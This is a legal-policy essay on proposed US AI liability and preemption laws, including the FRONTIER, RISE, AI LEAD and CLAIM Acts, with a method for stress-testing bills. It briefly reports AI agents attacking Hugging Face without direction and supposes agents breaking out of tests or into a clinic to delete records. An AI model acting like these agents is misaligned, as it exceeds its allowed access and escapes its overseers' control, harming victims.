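Adding an expiry date to an old immunity is harder than including one from the start. In May 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed ending Section 230 on December 31, 2025. They hoped the deadline would make technology companies help write a replacement. Congress did not pass the bill. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law.

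These proposals are right that platforms have little reason to negotiate while the law already favours them. The danger is that Congress sets the deadline and then fails to pass a replacement. Courts would then have to return to the common law that Section 230 displaced, including whatever is left of the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling that penalized Prodigy for moderating. Some services might stop moderating, and others might delete anything that attracted a complaint.

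The drafter could reduce this risk by writing the fallback rule into the sunset bill. For example, the broad immunity in clause (c)(1) could expire while a narrower rule remained that removing some posts does not make a service liable for the rest. The bill would also need to specify which law applies to posts written before the deadline and still online after it.

### Reviews, updates and retirement by judges

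A duty to review the law is weaker than a sunset clause, because the law stays as it is if nobody acts on the review. The EU's new product liability directive requires the European Commission to evaluate it by December 9, 2030, and every five years after that. The Commission's reports must cover, among other things, costs and benefits and the availability of insurance.

The 1985 directive also required a report every five years. The Commission's 2018 evaluation helped produce the new directive, but by then the old one was 33 years old. A review gives reformers evidence, but they still need to win a vote to change the law.

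Legislatures can also let an agency update a definition. From 1984, US courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details, and courts then check whether the agency stayed within that authority.

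Drafters should therefore specify in the statute who may change the definition of a term like "frontier model", in which direction and on what evidence. They should not leave the term vague and hope that an agency will stretch it to cover new systems.

Drafters who let an official update a threshold can easily overlook which way it may move. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Section 3 would let a Commerce Department official "increase" the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, which mentions no power to lower them. Training keeps getting more efficient, so a dangerous model may soon fall below the computation threshold. After *Loper Bright*, the official would struggle to persuade a court that a power to "increase"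 the thresholds includes a power to reduce them.

In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that judges should be able to treat an obsolete statute much like an old precedent, and modify or abandon it if it no longer fits the surrounding law. The legislature could then pass the statute again if it still wanted it. Like a sunset clause, this would make the statute's beneficiaries seek a new law, but only after a judge had found that the old one no longer fit.

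Calabresi thought judges already updated outdated statutes covertly, through strained interpretation. For example, California's 1872 code seemed to bar injured people from recovering anything if their own carelessness had contributed to an accident. In *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), the state's supreme court held that the code allowed the law to develop, and began dividing losses according to fault. The *Anderson* ruling on TikTok's recommendations may be a recent example, since the court reached a defensible result through a reading of Section 230 that is hard to reconcile with the statute's purpose.

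Letting judges openly retire outdated statutes would at least make them explain which assumption no longer held, as the Illinois court did for telegrams in 1871. But it would also give unelected judges power over policies they dislike, and nobody could be sure which statutes were safe. American courts have not adopted the proposal, so a drafter who wants something like it has to write it into the statute. For instance, an immunity could apply only while users can still identify and sue the person who wrote a harmful statement. A court could then find that this condition was no longer met without claiming the power to repeal the statute.

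### Why preemption matters

All these devices matter more when federal law preempts, or displaces, state law, because then only Congress or the federal courts can correct a bad rule. States can no longer correct it themselves and see how one another's corrections turn out. Telegraph customers in Illinois and Maine were left in this position after the 1910 Act displaced their states' rulings. Section 230(e)(3) likewise prevents a state legislature that thinks AOL should have been liable for ignoring Kenneth Zeran's complaints from passing a law that imposes such liability.

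Whether an ordinary injury claim survives a federal statute can depend on a few words. Three Supreme Court cases show how:

| Case | Federal wording | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) | States may not enforce "a law or regulation" setting a different boat safety standard | A boat motor had no guard on its propeller, which killed a woman | Survived |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | States may not impose a "requirement" that differs from or adds to federal ones for a medical device | A catheter burst during heart treatment | Barred |
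| *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) | Meeting a federal car safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law | A car had no driver's airbag | Barred |

In *Sprietsma*, the Court thought "a law or regulation" most naturally meant a statute or an agency's rule, not a jury's finding of negligence. The boat statute also had a savings clause (a provision that preserves other law) that mentioned common-law liability. In *Riegel*, the Court held that a duty imposed by tort law is a "requirement", just as a statutory duty is.

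*Geier* is the most important warning for a drafter, because the claim failed even though the statute had a savings clause. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Court held, five to four, that a duty to install airbags would conflict with that policy. If a federal agency let AI developers choose among several methods of testing, a developer could argue that no jury may find it careless for choosing the cheapest one.

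### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors. In return, it would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that this restriction was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025.

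According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would preserve common-law remedies, "including product liability claims", along with generally applicable laws and laws on the use of AI after release. Someone injured by a chatbot could still sue for negligence or defective design, as Megan Garcia did in Florida. The draft's preemption of state law would expire after three years, which the FAQ describes as a way to keep Congress engaged as case law and technology change.

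State legislatures would have less room to improve on that tort law. The draft defines "development" to include setting training objectives, fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release (quoted in Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). No existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have little guidance. Bullock expects them to consider a state law's effects as well as what it names. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. A state law on chatbots might fail in the same way if developers could comply only by changing how they train a model.

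In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, but only over independent auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks.

The two versions would probably treat state liability rules like this:

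| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence or product liability | Survives | Probably survives, as generally applicable law |
| A statute making developers strictly liable when an AI agent breaks into a network | Uncertain | Probably survives |
| A statute presuming carelessness if a developer skips an audit that the state requires | Probably barred | Probably barred |

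It is unclear how the June draft would treat the strict liability statute. The state would call the statute a rule about harm after release, while the developer would reply that it can avoid liability only by training the model differently. The state should usually win, because a developer that runs its own model can also monitor users and block attacks after release. A developer that publishes its model for download would have a better argument.

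The FRONTIER Act is clearer about which state laws it displaces, but it is worse in two respects. Its official summary preserves "generally applicable laws" without mentioning the common law, and it lists no expiry date for the preemption. The first omission may make no difference, because negligence is among the most generally applicable laws. But a model statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball explicitly includes common law among the general laws it preserves. So does a Senate bill whose savings clause covers "a body of common law", according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

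### Immunity for the auditors

The FRONTIER Act's largest direct change to tort law concerns auditors. Section 5(q) of the bill (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would make a licensed auditor immune under federal and state law from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by the auditor's willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that followed the bill's requirements and the government's guidelines could not be guilty of willful misconduct, even if the guidelines were out of date.

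The bill copies its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other products for health emergencies, but it leaves out important conditions. The 2005 immunity applies only under an official declaration that states how long the immunity lasts, and the law provides for a compensation fund. The auditors' immunity depends on whether they held a licence at the time of the assessment, and the bill's summary mentions no fund.

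It is reasonable to give auditors some protection from liability, because few firms would audit a frontier model for a modest fee if one mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Bullock observes of a similar arrangement in Illinois that the uncertain threat of a lawsuit is the main thing discouraging companies from hiring an auditor that approves everything. Federal licensing might replace that threat if officials revoked licences readily. A liability cap with compulsory insurance would protect auditors from ruin while still leaving them something to lose.

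The same bill has a good model for limiting the auditors' protection in time. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but a final order would lapse after 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new written finding based on the facts at that time. Congress could similarly let the auditors' immunity lapse every three years unless an official found, with published evidence, that auditors still could not buy adequate insurance. (Congress can't bind itself in this way, because a later Congress can pass a renewal without making any findings, but it can bind an agency.)

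### What speaks for one national rule

The sponsors mainly argue that AI crosses state lines. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan write that developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. People in states without AI safety laws deserve protection too. Developers can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state may in effect set the rules for the whole country, even though people elsewhere can't vote for its legislature. Ball adds that rules on how developers design and test models are hardest on startups and open-source projects, which have fewer lawyers.

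The Commerce Department has far more experience than the states in writing technical rules. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted" standards, but its law gives no agency express power to write them. Bullock thinks the federal government needs to start building expertise before it faces an emergency. Bullock would accept federal rules on auditing, transparency and reporting that displaced only state rules on the same subjects.

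These arguments are strong for safety plans and incident reports. Fifty different forms cost a developer a lot, and the fiftieth probably makes nobody safer. The arguments are weaker for compensation, because carmakers sell the same cars in every state despite differences in tort law, which they can insure against. If states may not change a federal rule, a mistake in it also does more harm. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling.

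AI changes quickly enough that three years is a long time for a ceiling on state law. In February, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 200-fold before the preemption expired. Bullock worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny.

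### After the November elections

Neither version had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). The Senate's separate duty-of-care talks had stalled before the election.

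Trahan has already changed position. On November 19 she called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only less protective state laws, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The industry group CCIA still wants a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

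The Trump administration has meanwhile tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge those laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would displace laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. According to Broadband Breakfast, the privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original. The threat of preemption may therefore influence states even if it has no legal basis.

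A floor would let states correct a federal rule that had become too lenient, but somebody would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Strict liability probably is. A safe harbour for audited developers might be more protective if it led to more audits, or less protective because it took claims away from victims. A drafter can avoid that argument for compensation by leaving it out of the preemption altogether:

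> Nothing in this Act displaces a claim for damages under state statutory or common law. Federal standards under this Act are minimum standards, and a state-law duty to take greater care does not conflict with them.

The first sentence would protect new state liability statutes as well as old court rulings, and the second is there because of *Geier*. Developers would still have one set of federal rules for reports and audits, but they would have to insure against differences in state tort law, as carmakers do.

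## Testing a draft against systems that do not exist yet

Once a bill has its definitions, standard of care, caps and expiry dates, the drafter can check how it would work if the technology changed. The drafter needs to know which facts the bill depends on and who would bear the loss if one of them stopped being true, but does not need to predict the next AI system.

### The procedure

1. List the facts that have to be true for each duty, limit or protection to make sense. For example, a rule that sellers answer only for defects present at the time of sale makes sense if sellers have no control over the product afterwards.
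2. Change one fact and leave the draft's wording alone.
3. Work out who would pay under that wording. The answer may be the victim, or it may be uncertain.
4. Ask whether that party could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. If it could not and somebody else could, reconsider the clause.

Five changes are worth trying on any AI bill:

- The system composes its messages instead of relaying what somebody else wrote.
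- It acts without anyone approving each step.
- Somebody alters it after the sale.
- Only the company that built it uses it.
- It causes harm far above the liability cap or, if there is no cap, far above what the defendant can pay.

These changes are plausible. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI was still testing its agents internally when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face in 2026 without anyone directing the attack.

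Drafters tend to read an ambiguous word in the sense they intended, so it helps to have two other people argue over the bill, one for the developer and the other for the victim.

### Three old rules, tested backwards

Suppose the people who wrote the telegraph tariff, Section 230(c)(1) and the EU's 1985 directive had used this procedure.

| Rule | Failure they would probably have caught | Failure they would probably have missed |
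|---|---|---|
| Telegraph tariff | A customer bears a loss that repeating the message could not have prevented | Telephone companies adopt similar limits without offering anything like repetition |
| Section 230(c)(1) | The victim cannot find the author, and the service leaves the post up | An endless feed harms a child, whatever the posts in it say |
| 1985 directive | A manufacturer escapes liability for its own later update | Nobody knows whether a downloaded program is a "movable" |

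For the telegraph, the most useful change to imagine is a very large loss. Frank Primrose could have guarded against his loss by paying to have his telegram repeated, but repetition only caught wrong words, so it could not have helped William Reese, whose telegram arrived weeks late.

A system that composes its own messages causes little trouble for Section 230, because the word "another" already excludes what a service writes itself from the immunity. But an immunity works like a liability cap of zero, so the drafters would have had to ask who bears a loss like Kenneth Zeran's. Zeran bears it himself, even though AOL could have removed the posts. Congress might have accepted that result to stop services from deleting everything that drew a complaint, but it would have done so knowingly.

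The 1985 directive fails when somebody alters the product after the sale. The new directive still leaves a gap for systems used internally, because a developer has a defence if it never placed the system on the market.

The five changes missed these failures because they all concern what a system does or who uses it. Downloading changed only how people received a program, and the telephone companies' limits came from lawyers and regulators reusing an idea. A drafter could add a sixth change to cover such reuse, in which somebody applies the rule to a business that lacks the duty or the option that justified it.

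Even this mixed record overstates how well the procedure works, because the five changes come partly from knowing how the old rules failed. A drafter in 1985 might have tested the directive against twenty changes, most of which never happened, and each condition added in response would have made it longer and harder to apply.

Trying the test only on rules that failed also hides its false alarms. The rule that a typed name can sign a telegram later worked well for e-mail, but a drafter who asked what would happen if a machine composed the message and typed the name would have worried about the rule generations too early. A bad result is therefore a reason to look at a clause again, not proof that it needs rewriting. The list of facts is worth keeping even if the drafter changes nothing, because a later court or legislature can use it to see which facts are no longer true.

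### The RISE Act

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. Lummis argues that these professionals should keep their duty to check a system's output and stand behind their advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). She says the bill does not create blanket immunity, because developers would have to disclose how their systems work.

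Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer is "immune from civil liability for errors" that its product makes when a "learned professional" uses it for a client. Before release, the developer must publish a model card describing the system's training data, testing and limitations, and a model specification containing the instructions that shape its behaviour. It must also tell professionals about known failures. The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

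The bill makes sense if the professional can check the system's work, the documents help with that check, and the check happens before the client gets hurt. The professional might be, for example, a physician who uses an AI system to choose drug doses.

If the system writes a whole treatment plan, the physician is liable for a careless mistake in it. This is reasonable while physicians can recognize a bad plan, but less so if the system draws on far more research than any physician could read, because the physician then mostly has to trust the plan. The bill does not end the developer's immunity at that point. Its definition of an error also includes misleading output that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, so the immunity covers the mistakes that a careful developer has the best chance of preventing.

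The bill does better if the system acts without approval. It defines a learned professional as someone who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". If the system renews prescriptions overnight and nobody reviews them, the physician is arguably not exercising judgment, in which case the developer loses its immunity. This is good drafting because the professional's judgment is what justifies the immunity, and the bill makes it a condition. The developer would reply that the physician exercised judgment by switching the system on. Lummis could settle the point by requiring that the professional have a real opportunity to review each decision before it affects the client.

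Updates are the bill's weakest point. After releasing a new version, the developer has 30 days to update the documents. Suppose a version released on June 1 confuses two drugs with similar names, and a patient takes the wrong one on June 20. The developer keeps its immunity, even though the physician's documents describe the older version. Even after the deadline, the developer loses protection only if its failure to update the documents caused the harm. The developer must describe the flaw but does not have to fix it, though a court might consider it reckless to leave a deadly flaw in place.

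The model card must describe the system "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers". If every developer publishes a thin model card, they may all qualify. This requirement makes industry custom the test, which Judge Learned Hand refused to do in a case about tugs without radios.

The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists no cosponsors for the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025 and no Senate action on it since its introduction.

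### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill with the opposite aim, the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Durbin argues that allowing victims to sue will force companies to design for safety, and the sponsors say companies now rush systems to market (the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) counters that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

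The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make a developer liable for careless design, poor warnings and broken promises about the product. It would also make the developer strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to use. The harm could include "financial or reputational injury", which product liability usually leaves out.

The bill's definition of an AI system is unlikely to become obsolete, because it covers software that helps make decisions using almost any "algorithmic or computational methods". A tax calculator would probably count as an AI system. Congress may have good reasons to impose strict liability for ordinary software, but it should do so deliberately and not through a definition of AI.

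The bill deals well with systems that compose their own answers. Its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that nobody had designed a dangerous answer. But the bill doesn't mention Section 230, so the developer could still try to raise it as a defence.

Agents that act without approval reveal a problem with the bill's rules for deployers, the people and businesses that run a system. The bill makes a deployer liable if it substantially modifies the system or "intentionally misuses" it. Suppose a firm carelessly gives a purchasing agent access to all its customers' accounts. The firm could have limited that access for free, but while the developer was solvent, a customer who lost money would probably have no claim against the firm under the bill. The customer could still sue under state negligence law, which the bill displaces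 only where the two conflict.

If the developer is insolvent, a deployer may be liable for whatever the developer would have owed. A small dental practice could therefore owe damages for a flaw it had no way to find. The practice could seek repayment from the developer, but a bankrupt company is unlikely to have the money. Victims need somebody solvent to pay, but requiring the developer to carry insurance would achieve this more fairly.

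The other two changes expose the same weakness. Strict liability applies only if the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". That phrase also appears in the 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on product liability, which much of the bill's test for defective design closely follows. The senators copied a rule for goods that leave the seller's hands and applied it to software that the seller often keeps running.

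Under this bill, Marta's claim over her kitchen assistant would face the same difficulty as under Florida law. She would have to argue that the developer distributed the assistant again with each update, and the bill does not settle whether an update counts as distribution.

A developer that uses a model only internally may never have sold or distributed it. Section 301 also allows only individuals and attorneys general to sue, so Hugging Face could not bring its own claim under the bill, even though the headings of the main liability sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

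| What changes | RISE Act: who pays, and could they have prevented it? | AI LEAD Act: who pays, and could they have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system composes its own answers | The physician, if able to spot the mistake | The developer, usually yes |
| It acts without approval | Probably the developer, under ordinary law | The developer, though a careless deployer might have prevented it more cheaply |
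| Its developer updates it | The physician, perhaps without accurate documents | Uncertain |
| Only its developer uses it | The developer, under ordinary law | Probably nobody under the bill, so the victim needs a state-law claim |
| The harm exceeds what the defendant can pay | The patient, no | The deployer, often no |

The AI LEAD Act would also cover harm that happened before it passed, as long as the lawsuit was filed afterward. *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says this may be unfair. Retroactive liability can compensate people, but it can't change how careful anyone was before the law passed.

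### Proposals from late 2026

By October 2026, deciding who pays for an AI agent's actions had become urgent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an agent acting on its own. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

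On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and Stanciuc reported that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. This clearly addresses agents that act without approval, because a victim would not have to find a human who made a mistake. How the draft would apply to updates and internal use depends on how it defines an agent and a developer, and on whether it ties liability to a sale.

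Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed a narrower bill about hacking by AI agents. Hawley said it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Stanciuc described the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. These standards differ because a developer that honestly but carelessly underestimated its model might fail to set reasonable limits without being reckless. Under the recklessness standard, the victim would then bear the loss. The bill at least accounts for users' ability to prevent some attacks, whereas the AI LEAD Act does so only for deployers that modify or intentionally misuse a system.

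In November, Democrats were preparing further bills for the next Congress that would require independent testing of advanced AI, strengthen consumer protection and perhaps clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The article identified no specific bill. Drafters at this stage can still use the five changes to decide what the law should cover, which is much easier than fixing a clause that several committees have already negotiated.

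### Redrafting the time of sale

The phrase "at the time of sale or distribution" in the AI LEAD Act is a good candidate for redrafting, because it causes problems both with updates and with internal use. A replacement could base liability on the developer's control:

> The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it caused the harm or, if the developer had lost control of it by then, when the developer last had control. A developer has control while it runs the product or can change, restrict or stop it, even if it has sold or distributed the product. It is no defence that the product acted without instructions.

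The last sentence adapts a provision in a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The bill never allows the defence that a model "acted on its own". Without such a sentence, a developer might argue that nobody was "using" an agent that had broken out of a test. The drafter would also have to let businesses sue and make the same change to the bill's rules on design defects.

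| System and harm | AI LEAD Act as introduced | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| An update to a chatbot makes it recommend a dangerous mix of medicines, and a user falls ill | Uncertain, because the chatbot was safe when the user subscribed | The developer is liable if the advice resulted from a defect |
| A purchasing agent is as safe as possible in 2027, but by 2029 its developer has ignored a cheap fix for a new kind of fraud | The developer is probably not liable | The developer is probably liable, because it still ran the agent and could have fixed it |
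| An agent team running unattended inside the company that built it breaks into a clinic and deletes records, and a patient gets the wrong treatment | The developer is probably not liable, because nobody sold or distributed the agents | The developer is liable if a defect led to the break-in, even if the agents had escaped its control by then |

The redraft makes the law less certain for developers. Under the original clause, a developer knows on the day it sells a product which version a court will examine. Under the new one, it has to keep up with new dangers and safeguards for as long as it runs the product. A company that releases four models a year and runs each for three years would have twelve to monitor at once. Its insurer would have to price a risk that could change during the policy.

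Courts would also have to decide what counts as control, for example when a developer can cancel a customer's licence but cannot reach the customer's copy. Some developers might limit their liability by retiring old models that customers still depended on. Others might give up control by publishing a model for download, which would end their responsibility for later dangers, although they would still be liable for defects present at release.

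A grace period for fixing newly discovered dangers would restore some certainty. The RISE Act's 30 days would be too long for an agent that can repeat a mistake thousands of times in an afternoon. The drafter could instead allow a few days if the developer switches off the dangerous feature while fixing it. But some customers will need that feature, and the developer may owe them damages for switching it off.
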